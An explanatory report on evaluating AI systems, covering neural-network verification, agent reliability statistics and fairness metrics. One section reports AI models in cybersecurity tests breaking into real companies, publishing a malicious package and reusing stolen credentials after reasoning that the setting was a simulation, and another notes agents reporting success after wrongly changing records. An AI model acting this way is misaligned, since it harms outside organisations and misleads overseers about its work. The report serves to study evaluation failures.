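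The competition report also shows how much accuracy developers give up to make proof possible. One set uses networks that Kaulen trained to be easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the better of the two networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%. The RobustBench leader's robust accuracy at the same limit is about twice that certified accuracy, but a future attack could lower it, whereas no attack within the limit can lower the certified accuracy if the verifier is correct. Across six such networks, the winning verifier ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

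### Small controllers and narrow properties

Proofs are most useful for small networks with a precisely defined job. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 units. Checking their ten safety properties originally took seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. Three tools in the 2026 competition resolved all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

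With so few inputs, a proof can cover far more than the inputs close to one example. Another set of questions concerns controllers for simple machines, whose properties must hold for every state in the machine's operating range. The winner settled all 12 questions, half of them with counterexamples. Counterexamples are also useful because they give engineers a specific failure to fix before release.

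Even here, a proof guarantees how a system will behave only if it starts from an accurate enough description of the world. The winner answered all 80 questions about whether a drone controller is stable. But those questions represent the drone's movement with a second small network, trained to approximate flight in two dimensions, so a real drone in wind may behave differently.

Proofs can also cover natural changes if someone can describe them mathematically. In one set, a network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. The winner proved that a classifier would read them correctly in 64 of 72 cases and found counterexamples in the other eight. Another set concerns a camera that moves slightly in a room. The winner produced proofs for 93 of 100 questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

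### From the verified network to the running software

A proof about a network may not apply to the software that people use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually convert a trained model into another file format before verifying it, and the conversion can change the model's behaviour. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Rounding can overturn a guarantee when two classes have almost equal scores. To help developers of verifiers address rounding, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct verdicts are known.

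TorchLean narrows the gap between the network that is verified and the one that runs by using the same definition for both. The definition is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An outside verifier can do the computationally intensive search and supply a certificate, which Lean then checks, so users need not trust the verifier. The proof does not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors, and TorchLean marks that code as outside the proof.

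The size of neural networks is also a problem for this approach. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing out a network in a proof assistant such as Lean may crash the program, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters.

AI has begun to write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 questions with no wrong answers. The competition did not require proofs that a separate program could check, so a bug in Vibecheck could still produce a false proof. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. With that requirement, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI had written the verifier.

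### Harm that no formula describes

Verification needs an exact statement of what must hold, and "no unintended harm" is not exact enough. For example, nobody can specify every X-ray that another hospital might produce. Starbucks' scheduling software disrupted workers' lives, but that harm was not a property of its forecast of customer traffic. Developers therefore prove properties they can state exactly, such as that small changes to an image will not alter the model's answer.

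Aiming at such a substitute can make a system worse. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "specification overfitting" for when a system improves on a stated metric but gets worse at its main task or at other things people wanted from it. An extreme example is a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis. A verifier could prove it perfectly robust, since no change to an X-ray would alter its answer, but the model would be useless. Kaulen's certified networks show a milder version of this problem, since they are much less accurate on unaltered photographs than networks with ordinary training.

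Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 highly cited papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured robustness, fairness or specific capabilities. Sixty-two tried to improve the metric as well as measure it. Most of the 74 also reported accuracy on the main task, which would expose the useless model above. But 26 had no further analysis that could reveal overfitting, and only two compared several metrics and also examined task performance in detail. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the metric, and just one gave concrete advice.

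These counts show how seldom researchers looked for specification overfitting. They don't show how often it happened. Practice may have improved since 2023, but developers will likely have more incentive to optimize for particular metrics as laws start to treat those metrics as evidence of compliance. A certified radius is much easier to interpret when the developer also publishes the model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on data from a new source.

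## Testing the reliability of language models and agents

Language models, which write text in response to a request called a prompt, are harder to test than image classifiers. People can ask them for almost anything, in any words, so a test set can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Models also usually choose each word partly at random, so a prompt that produces a good answer on one run may produce a bad one on the next. Testers can switch off most of this randomness, but rounding differences that vary with the load on the servers still change some outputs.

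Agents add another difficulty because they act over many steps. An agent may look up a customer, read the refund policy, change an order and write a reply, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, refunding the right one later does not recover the money.

Testers therefore need to measure reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds when they repeat or reword the same task.

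### Success on every run

Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ and that its runs are independent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the usual measures:

- Pass@1 is ρ, the chance that a single run succeeds.
- Pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- Passᵏ is ρᵏ, the chance that all k runs succeed.

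Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep one that works, while passᵏ is more relevant to an agent that changes customers' accounts without supervision.

To score a whole benchmark, testers average the chosen measure over its tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight independent runs of a task. Another agent might always succeed at half the tasks and succeed 80% of the time at the other half. Its average success rate is also 90%, but its average chance of succeeding on all eight runs is 58%, or (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2.

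Real models differ in the same way. On the financial auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded on 29% of single runs. GLM-5.2 succeeded on all eight runs 16% of the time, while Kimi K3's rate rounded to zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 69% of single runs and on all eight runs 44% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded on all eight runs about 5% of the time.

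*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Another model played the customer. Software checked whether the final database contained every required change and no others. The table shows how five of the models did.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
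|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. It also had far more that it failed on every attempt. Consistent failures are easier to manage because a company can find those tasks in testing and give them to a person. With Kimi-K3, the company would not know which of 408 tasks would go wrong on a given day.

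In most failed runs, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent changed a record incorrectly, in some cases while reporting success. The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones because Li and colleagues instructed them to cooperate and did not design them to misremember facts or change their minds.

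The same multiplication is also a poor way to predict success across the steps within a long task. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software tasks made of up to 20 linked subtasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9% of single subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. One reason is that the grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps that mattered to it. Another is that errors cluster, because a model that succeeds at the start of a chain tends to succeed at the rest. Across all the models, success still fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of 20, excluding chains from two problem groups that no model or almost no model could complete.

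### How many runs a test needs

Repeating a test reduces only part of the uncertainty in its result. Milletarì and Kundu separate noise between runs from differences between tasks:

variance of the average = τ² / M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / (M × N)

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and τ² is the variance of ρ across tasks. For the agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest, the standard error of its average success rate on 100 such tasks is 3 percentage points with one run per task and 1.4 points with eight. Repeating those tasks more times never brings the error below 1 point. Only adding tasks can reduce it further, and the tasks must still resemble the agent's real work for the average to apply to that work.

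Small differences between agents also take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about nine runs of a benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point one. A one-point lead from a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. An agent with that failure rate would still fail about 100 times a day if it handled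 a million requests a day.

Public tests for harmful outputs are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of test prompts. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700. On a set of 313 prompts, a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score.

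A test with a strict pass mark can still give the wrong result if it has too few runs. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a 100-run test for robot skills, such as stacking bowls. A skill that triggers a safety stop in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without one. The researchers re-ran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts and concluded that the original result was correct for two of them and that a third had probably failed through bad luck. The fourth was too close to call.

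The rule of three also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. Thirty thousand repeats of ten easy requests would reveal little about how the system handles an unusual one.

### Reliability and capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether reliability had improved along with accuracy. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA had 165 tasks that involved web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulated airline customer service, and they used 26 of its tasks. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats.

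Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models became better at estimating their overall chance of success, and the newest ones broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. But their results still varied between runs, and on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

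These results partly reflect how consistency is defined. For a task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 20% to 80%, its consistency score would stay at 0.36, while its chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task would rise from 0.03% to 33%. The study shows that reliability, measured separately from accuracy, has lagged, but not that users encounter as many failures as before.

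Rabanser and colleagues argue that, contrary to a common view, high capability makes models reliable only when their accuracy is nearly perfect. Results on APIFlow-Bench support both views. The leading models were close to the ceiling on most tasks, and their success rates fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points when Wan and colleagues required success on all five runs. GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 26.3 points. Every model succeeded at least once in five runs on more than 85% of tasks. On harder work, the gap between occasional and consistent success is still large. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents scored two to three times lower when they had to succeed on all three runs than when one success was enough.

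Newer models are not always more consistent or more accurate. On the office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than the older GPT-5.4, but there were many more tasks that it solved on every run. On FinancialAuditBench, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 44%, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 13% of tasks on all eight runs, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company choosing an agent would learn more from repeated runs on its own tasks than from a model's release date.

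How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether anyone checks its work. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten may be useful if a programmer reviews everything it writes, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds on its own.

### Sensitivity to wording

Reliability also means performing equally well on requests that mean the same thing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2024 finding that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Another 2024 study, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that rewording the instructions could change which model ranked higher.

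More recent tests suggest smaller effects, though they used different models and changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested was sensitive to prompt changes. Typing errors and altered spacing reduced accuracy by several points, even in the largest models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which replaced words with synonyms and rearranged sentences, found that the relation between a model's size and its robustness depended on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found modest improvements in the latest models. They also found that most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.

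Some model behaviour is stable when questions are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two subjects in trouble they would deal with first, such as a dog or a painting left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of these questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the answers of four models. But the rewrites stayed close to a template, and the questions were about priorities, not tasks with a right answer.

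Brittlebench notes that paraphrases written by a language model may make a request easier to handle, because they standardise the language. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, so their results may understate the effect of the hurried or ungrammatical requests that real users send.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testing can itself cause unintended harm. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A later search found a fourth incident, and in September Anthropic published an assessment of the models' behaviour.

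Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments, had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could search. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

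In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

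An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

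In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the models' behaviour on the test set-up and said that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

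The later explanation is better supported because it rests on experiments. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently.

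Other developers had similar accidents. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. According to Kerns' *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, but reportedly took no information. Willison (2026) quotes a press report that Irregular was also involved in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents. If several developers depend on one supplier, a weakness in its procedures can affect all of them.

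Better configuration would have prevented some of these incidents but not all. OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given it access.

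A test environment for capable agents therefore needs its own safety checks. Before each run, testers can confirm that the environment is isolated and state which systems the agent may touch. They can then monitor the run live. Anthropic says that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner, and that stating the scope clearly might have kept Claude off the internet. The organisations harmed had not agreed to take part in any test, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Safeguards and monitoring add further protection, but neither catches every failure.

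### From test results to real use

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated. The six harmful runs found in July were also only about 1 in 23,500 of the runs searched. A few thousand clean runs could not have ruled out such a rate, though the rate was presumably much higher among runs that encountered a suitable real target.

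Noise in the test results also obscured a warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

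Benchmark scores can also mislead because a model may recall an answer without being able to do the task. This can happen when a benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers have entered the model's training data. An agent with web access may also find the answers online during the test. Wan and colleagues tested their 19 models before publishing the APIFlow-Bench solutions, so that release could not have contaminated those scores, but later models may have trained on the solutions. They gave each task a unique marker to help developers exclude it from training data, and they intend to rely on a private set of tasks for future comparisons.

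A benchmark may also fail to measure what its name suggests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24. On the corrected set, accuracy rose and the models looked less overconfident, since they no longer lost marks for confident answers that were right. In APIFlow-Bench, a reviewer found six ways to make the grader accept wrong work or reject correct work, and Wan and colleagues fixed all six. Every model failed the same 18 of the 226 chains. The grader for those chains checked steps that the instructions did not mention, so the failures may reflect unclear instructions instead of a lack of skill.

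Even a sound test may not predict real behaviour if the model treats it as a test. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it detects an evaluation, making the results too favourable. The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model may also behave worse, since its reasoning used the supposed simulation to justify actions that it had called unacceptable on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage models to assume they are in a simulation, because many training tasks are simulated.

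Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% figure does not establish how often they would take them on a real network. A more realistic test could give a better estimate, but connecting it to the live internet to make it realistic also puts outsiders at risk.

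## Measuring and correcting unequal treatment

A system can be accurate and reliable on average and still serve some groups worse than others. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give two examples. Programs that detect melanoma are more accurate on lighter skin, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single accuracy figure for everyone hides both problems, so testers calculate results for each group and compare them using a fairness metric.

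AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, includes more than 70 fairness metrics, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025). Most of the common ones are calculated from the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

### Three kinds of equality

Suppose a court uses a program that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. The table gives invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

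| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend (false positives, FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged but reoffended (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 760 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true. Here it is the share who reoffended, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The counts also give four other rates:

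- The selection rate is (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of the group that the program flags. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of people who did not reoffend but have a flag. It is 20% in group A and 5% in group B.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is FN / (FN + TP), the share of reoffenders that the program missed. It is 20% in both groups.
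- The positive predictive value (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who did reoffend. It is 80% in both groups.

Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity. Equal error rates, or equalised odds, means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are both the same across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that the program catch the same share of true cases in each group. Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, means that a flagged person is equally likely to be a true case in each group.

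The program in the table has equal predictive value and equal opportunity for both groups, but its selection rates differ. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold the COMPAS risk score to American courts, both used correct figures in their dispute over the score. ProPublica objected that its false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to reoffend. In ProPublica's data, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

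### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that such disputes are unavoidable when base rates differ. In the argument, P is the number of people in a group who reoffend and N is the number who do not.

1. The program catches a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, so TP = P × (1 − FNR).
2. Rearranging the definition of PPV gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
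3. The FPR is FP / N. If p is the base rate, P / N equals p / (1 − p). Substituting gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A, whose base rate is 0.5, and 0.25 for group B, whose base rate is 0.2. The false positive rates therefore have to be 20% and 5%. With PPV and FNR equal across groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the program's flags are never wrong, or the program catches nobody.

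A court could still require equal false positive rates, but the program would then do worse on another measure. To raise group B's rate to 20% while catching the same share of reoffenders, the program would have to flag 120 more people who would not have reoffended, and only half of its flags in group B would then be correct. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping the same predictive value, it would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders.

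Equal selection rates cause a similar problem. If the program flagged 350 people in each group, at least 150 of its flags in group B would be wrong, since only 200 people in that group reoffended.

Better predictions make the conflict less serious. If the PPV rose to 0.95 in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the difference would harm far fewer people.

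### Choosing a metric or changing the decision

One approach is to choose the metric according to the harm at stake. If a flag sends people to jail, a false positive takes away someone's freedom, so it makes sense to compare false positive rates across groups. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan, so false negative rates matter more. An employer reviewing applications might compare the share of qualified applicants from each group who reach the interview.

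This advice works best when one kind of mistake is clearly worse. In the court example, false positives harm defendants and false negatives harm future victims, so the developer who chooses a metric has to decide whose harm counts for more, and no calculation can settle that.

Another reply is to leave the score alone and change the decision. In the court example, the harm comes from detaining people. If the court instead sent flagged defendants a reminder of their next hearing or offered them drug treatment, a false positive would do them little harm, and unequal false positive rates would matter much less. This option is not always available, since an employer with one vacancy, for example, has to turn down every applicant but one.

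A model may also be built to predict the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they received less care, so the program underestimated their needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

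Fairness metrics can miss such mistakes because they usually rely on the recorded outcome being correct. In criminal justice data, "reoffended" often means that the police arrested the person again. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its base rate of reoffending will look higher, and the error rates and predictive values will be wrong. Selection rates do not depend on the recorded outcome, which is one reason to compare them too.

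### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which give employers a simple test based on selection rates. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

In their *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the other agencies call the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies and say that it is not a legal definition. In one of their examples, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the highest rate, so only the rate for American Indian applicants falls below the 80% threshold. The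 employer would then need evidence that its selection procedure was valid, for example that test scores predicted job performance, or some other legal justification.

Software makes it easy to use the ratio as a pass mark, and some official assessment tools include it. New York City's required audits of hiring software report the same kind of ratio. Using it as a pass mark produces both false passes and false failures.

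Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from another. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio between them is 70% and the employer fails the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%. But if both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large would still appear about four times in ten. If just one selection moved from the first group to the second, the ratio would rise to 89% and the employer would pass.

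Suppose a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,200 of 10,000 from another. The second group's selection rate is 84% of the first's, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. But the gap of 8 percentage points is about 11 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At the first group's rate, the employer would have selected 800 more people from the second group.

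The agencies foresaw both errors. Their guidelines allow for small samples and count smaller gaps as adverse impact when the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The agencies also explain that they kept the ratio instead of replacing it with a significance test because such a test would miss even large real differences in small samples.

The ratio also depends on whether a tester counts selections or rejections. In another of the agencies' examples, a ban on applicants with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 94%, which passes. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact.

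The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the guidelines, was unconstitutional. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027.

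Employers still have reason to check their selection tools. The vote leaves in place disparate-impact liability under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The June opinion also lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

### When a gap justifies action

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, argue that fairness toolkits leave out the step of deciding whether a gap calls for action. A toolkit can show that a model's detection rate for true cases is four percentage points lower in one group, but not whether the company should retrain the model. Some teams spend money trying to fix gaps that are random noise, and others dismiss gaps that persist.

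Fan and Wang's method, published in August 2026, recommends intervening, collecting more data, monitoring, or taking no action. It bases this recommendation on the observed gap, the estimated probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of true cases in the smaller group. The evidence it requires depends on the stakes, the cost of intervening, and how easily the company could reverse the decision.

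By this logic, the employer that selected 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 should collect more data. The one that selected 5,000 and 4,200 has enough evidence to act if it considers an 8-point gap worth acting on.

In simulations, Fan and Wang compared their method with simpler rules. A false alarm is an intervention that the true gap did not justify.

| Rule for intervening | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
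|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap only | 37.38% | 16.05% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval only | 22.70% | 44.83% | 1.624 |
| Always intervene | 99.54% | 0.46% | 1.505 |
| Fan and Wang's method | 3.68% | 4.79% | 0.966 |

The confidence-interval rule missed almost half of the cases that needed action, which supports the agencies' long-standing concern about relying on significance tests. Fan and Wang's method made far fewer errors of both kinds than the observed-gap rule, but its average cost was only 19.2% lower, presumably because data collection and monitoring add to the cost. Fan and Wang also report a miss rate of 0.46% for a rule that always intervenes, even though such a rule cannot miss any bias, so their error rates may not measure quite what their names suggest.

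Fan and Wang also applied their method to 38 audits of standard fairness datasets. The observed-gap rule recommended intervening in 32. Their method recommended intervening in eight and collecting more data in 20 others. The correct decisions in these audits are unknown, so the results show how much the recommendations would change, but not that the new ones are better. Fan and Wang also did not follow any company that used the method on a deployed system.

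The method works worst when serious bias is rare. In the simulation of that case, the adjusted version's loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best possible rule because it waited too long for evidence. Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from elsewhere, sampling more people from the affected group, or acting as a precaution when waiting would be too harmful.

### Correcting a model before, during and after training

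AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, offer developers corrections at three stages. The table gives examples.

| Stage | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing, disparate impact remover | Correlation remover | Training data with group labels | May discard useful information |
| During training | Prejudice remover | Exponentiated gradient | Group labels and control of training | More computation, often some accuracy |
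| After training | Reject option classification | Threshold optimiser | The model's scores and each new person's group | Different treatment of people with the same score |

Reweighing makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose a company's past records cover 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that it hired 60 from group A and 30 from group B, an overall rate of 45%. Reweighing gives each hired person from group A a weight of 45/60, or 0.75, and each hired person from group B a weight of 45/30, or 1.5. It also adjusts the weights of the rejected applicants, so that each group's weighted totals are 45 hires and 55 rejections. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate group B with rejection.

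The disparate impact remover changes a model's inputs. It shifts each group's values towards a common distribution while keeping the order of people within each group, so the top tenth of each group ends up with similar values. The correlation remover subtracts the part of each input that group membership predicts linearly. Nonlinear relationships may remain, and a flexible model can still learn from them.

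During training, the prejudice remover adds a penalty to the model's objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × dependence of the predictions on group membership

A larger λ pushes the model more strongly toward predictions that do not depend on group, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The exponentiated gradient method instead lets the developer set a limit, such as a maximum gap in false positive rates between groups. It trains a model, gives more weight to the examples that would help close the gap, and repeats. The final system uses one of these models at random for each prediction, so the same applicant could receive different answers on different days.

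After a model is trained, the threshold optimiser sets a separate cut-off score for each group to meet the chosen fairness metric. Reject option classification changes only decisions with scores close to the cut-off, favouring the disadvantaged group. A company can apply either method to a model it bought and cannot retrain. But both methods use group membership in individual decisions, and since 1991 US law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

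Correcting unequal treatment doesn't always reduce accuracy. Mim describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which adding more input features improved fairness by up to 38%. A model with more information may rely less on crude substitutes for group membership, so looking for better data is worthwhile before accepting a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Fairness software is another weakness. Mim examined 62 public repositories and found that only 20 were actively maintained. Practitioners can also misapply a well-maintained toolkit.

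### What corrections leave unsolved

All of these corrections require data on who belongs to which group, which many organisations lack. Raman and colleagues want companies to collect more of this data, but warn that disclosing it can be unsafe for people such as non-citizens and queer people. They recommend keeping the data separate from other systems and collecting only the attributes that a test needs. Guessing group membership from names or addresses avoids asking people, but wrong guesses distort the metric, and the guesses can expose people to surveillance.

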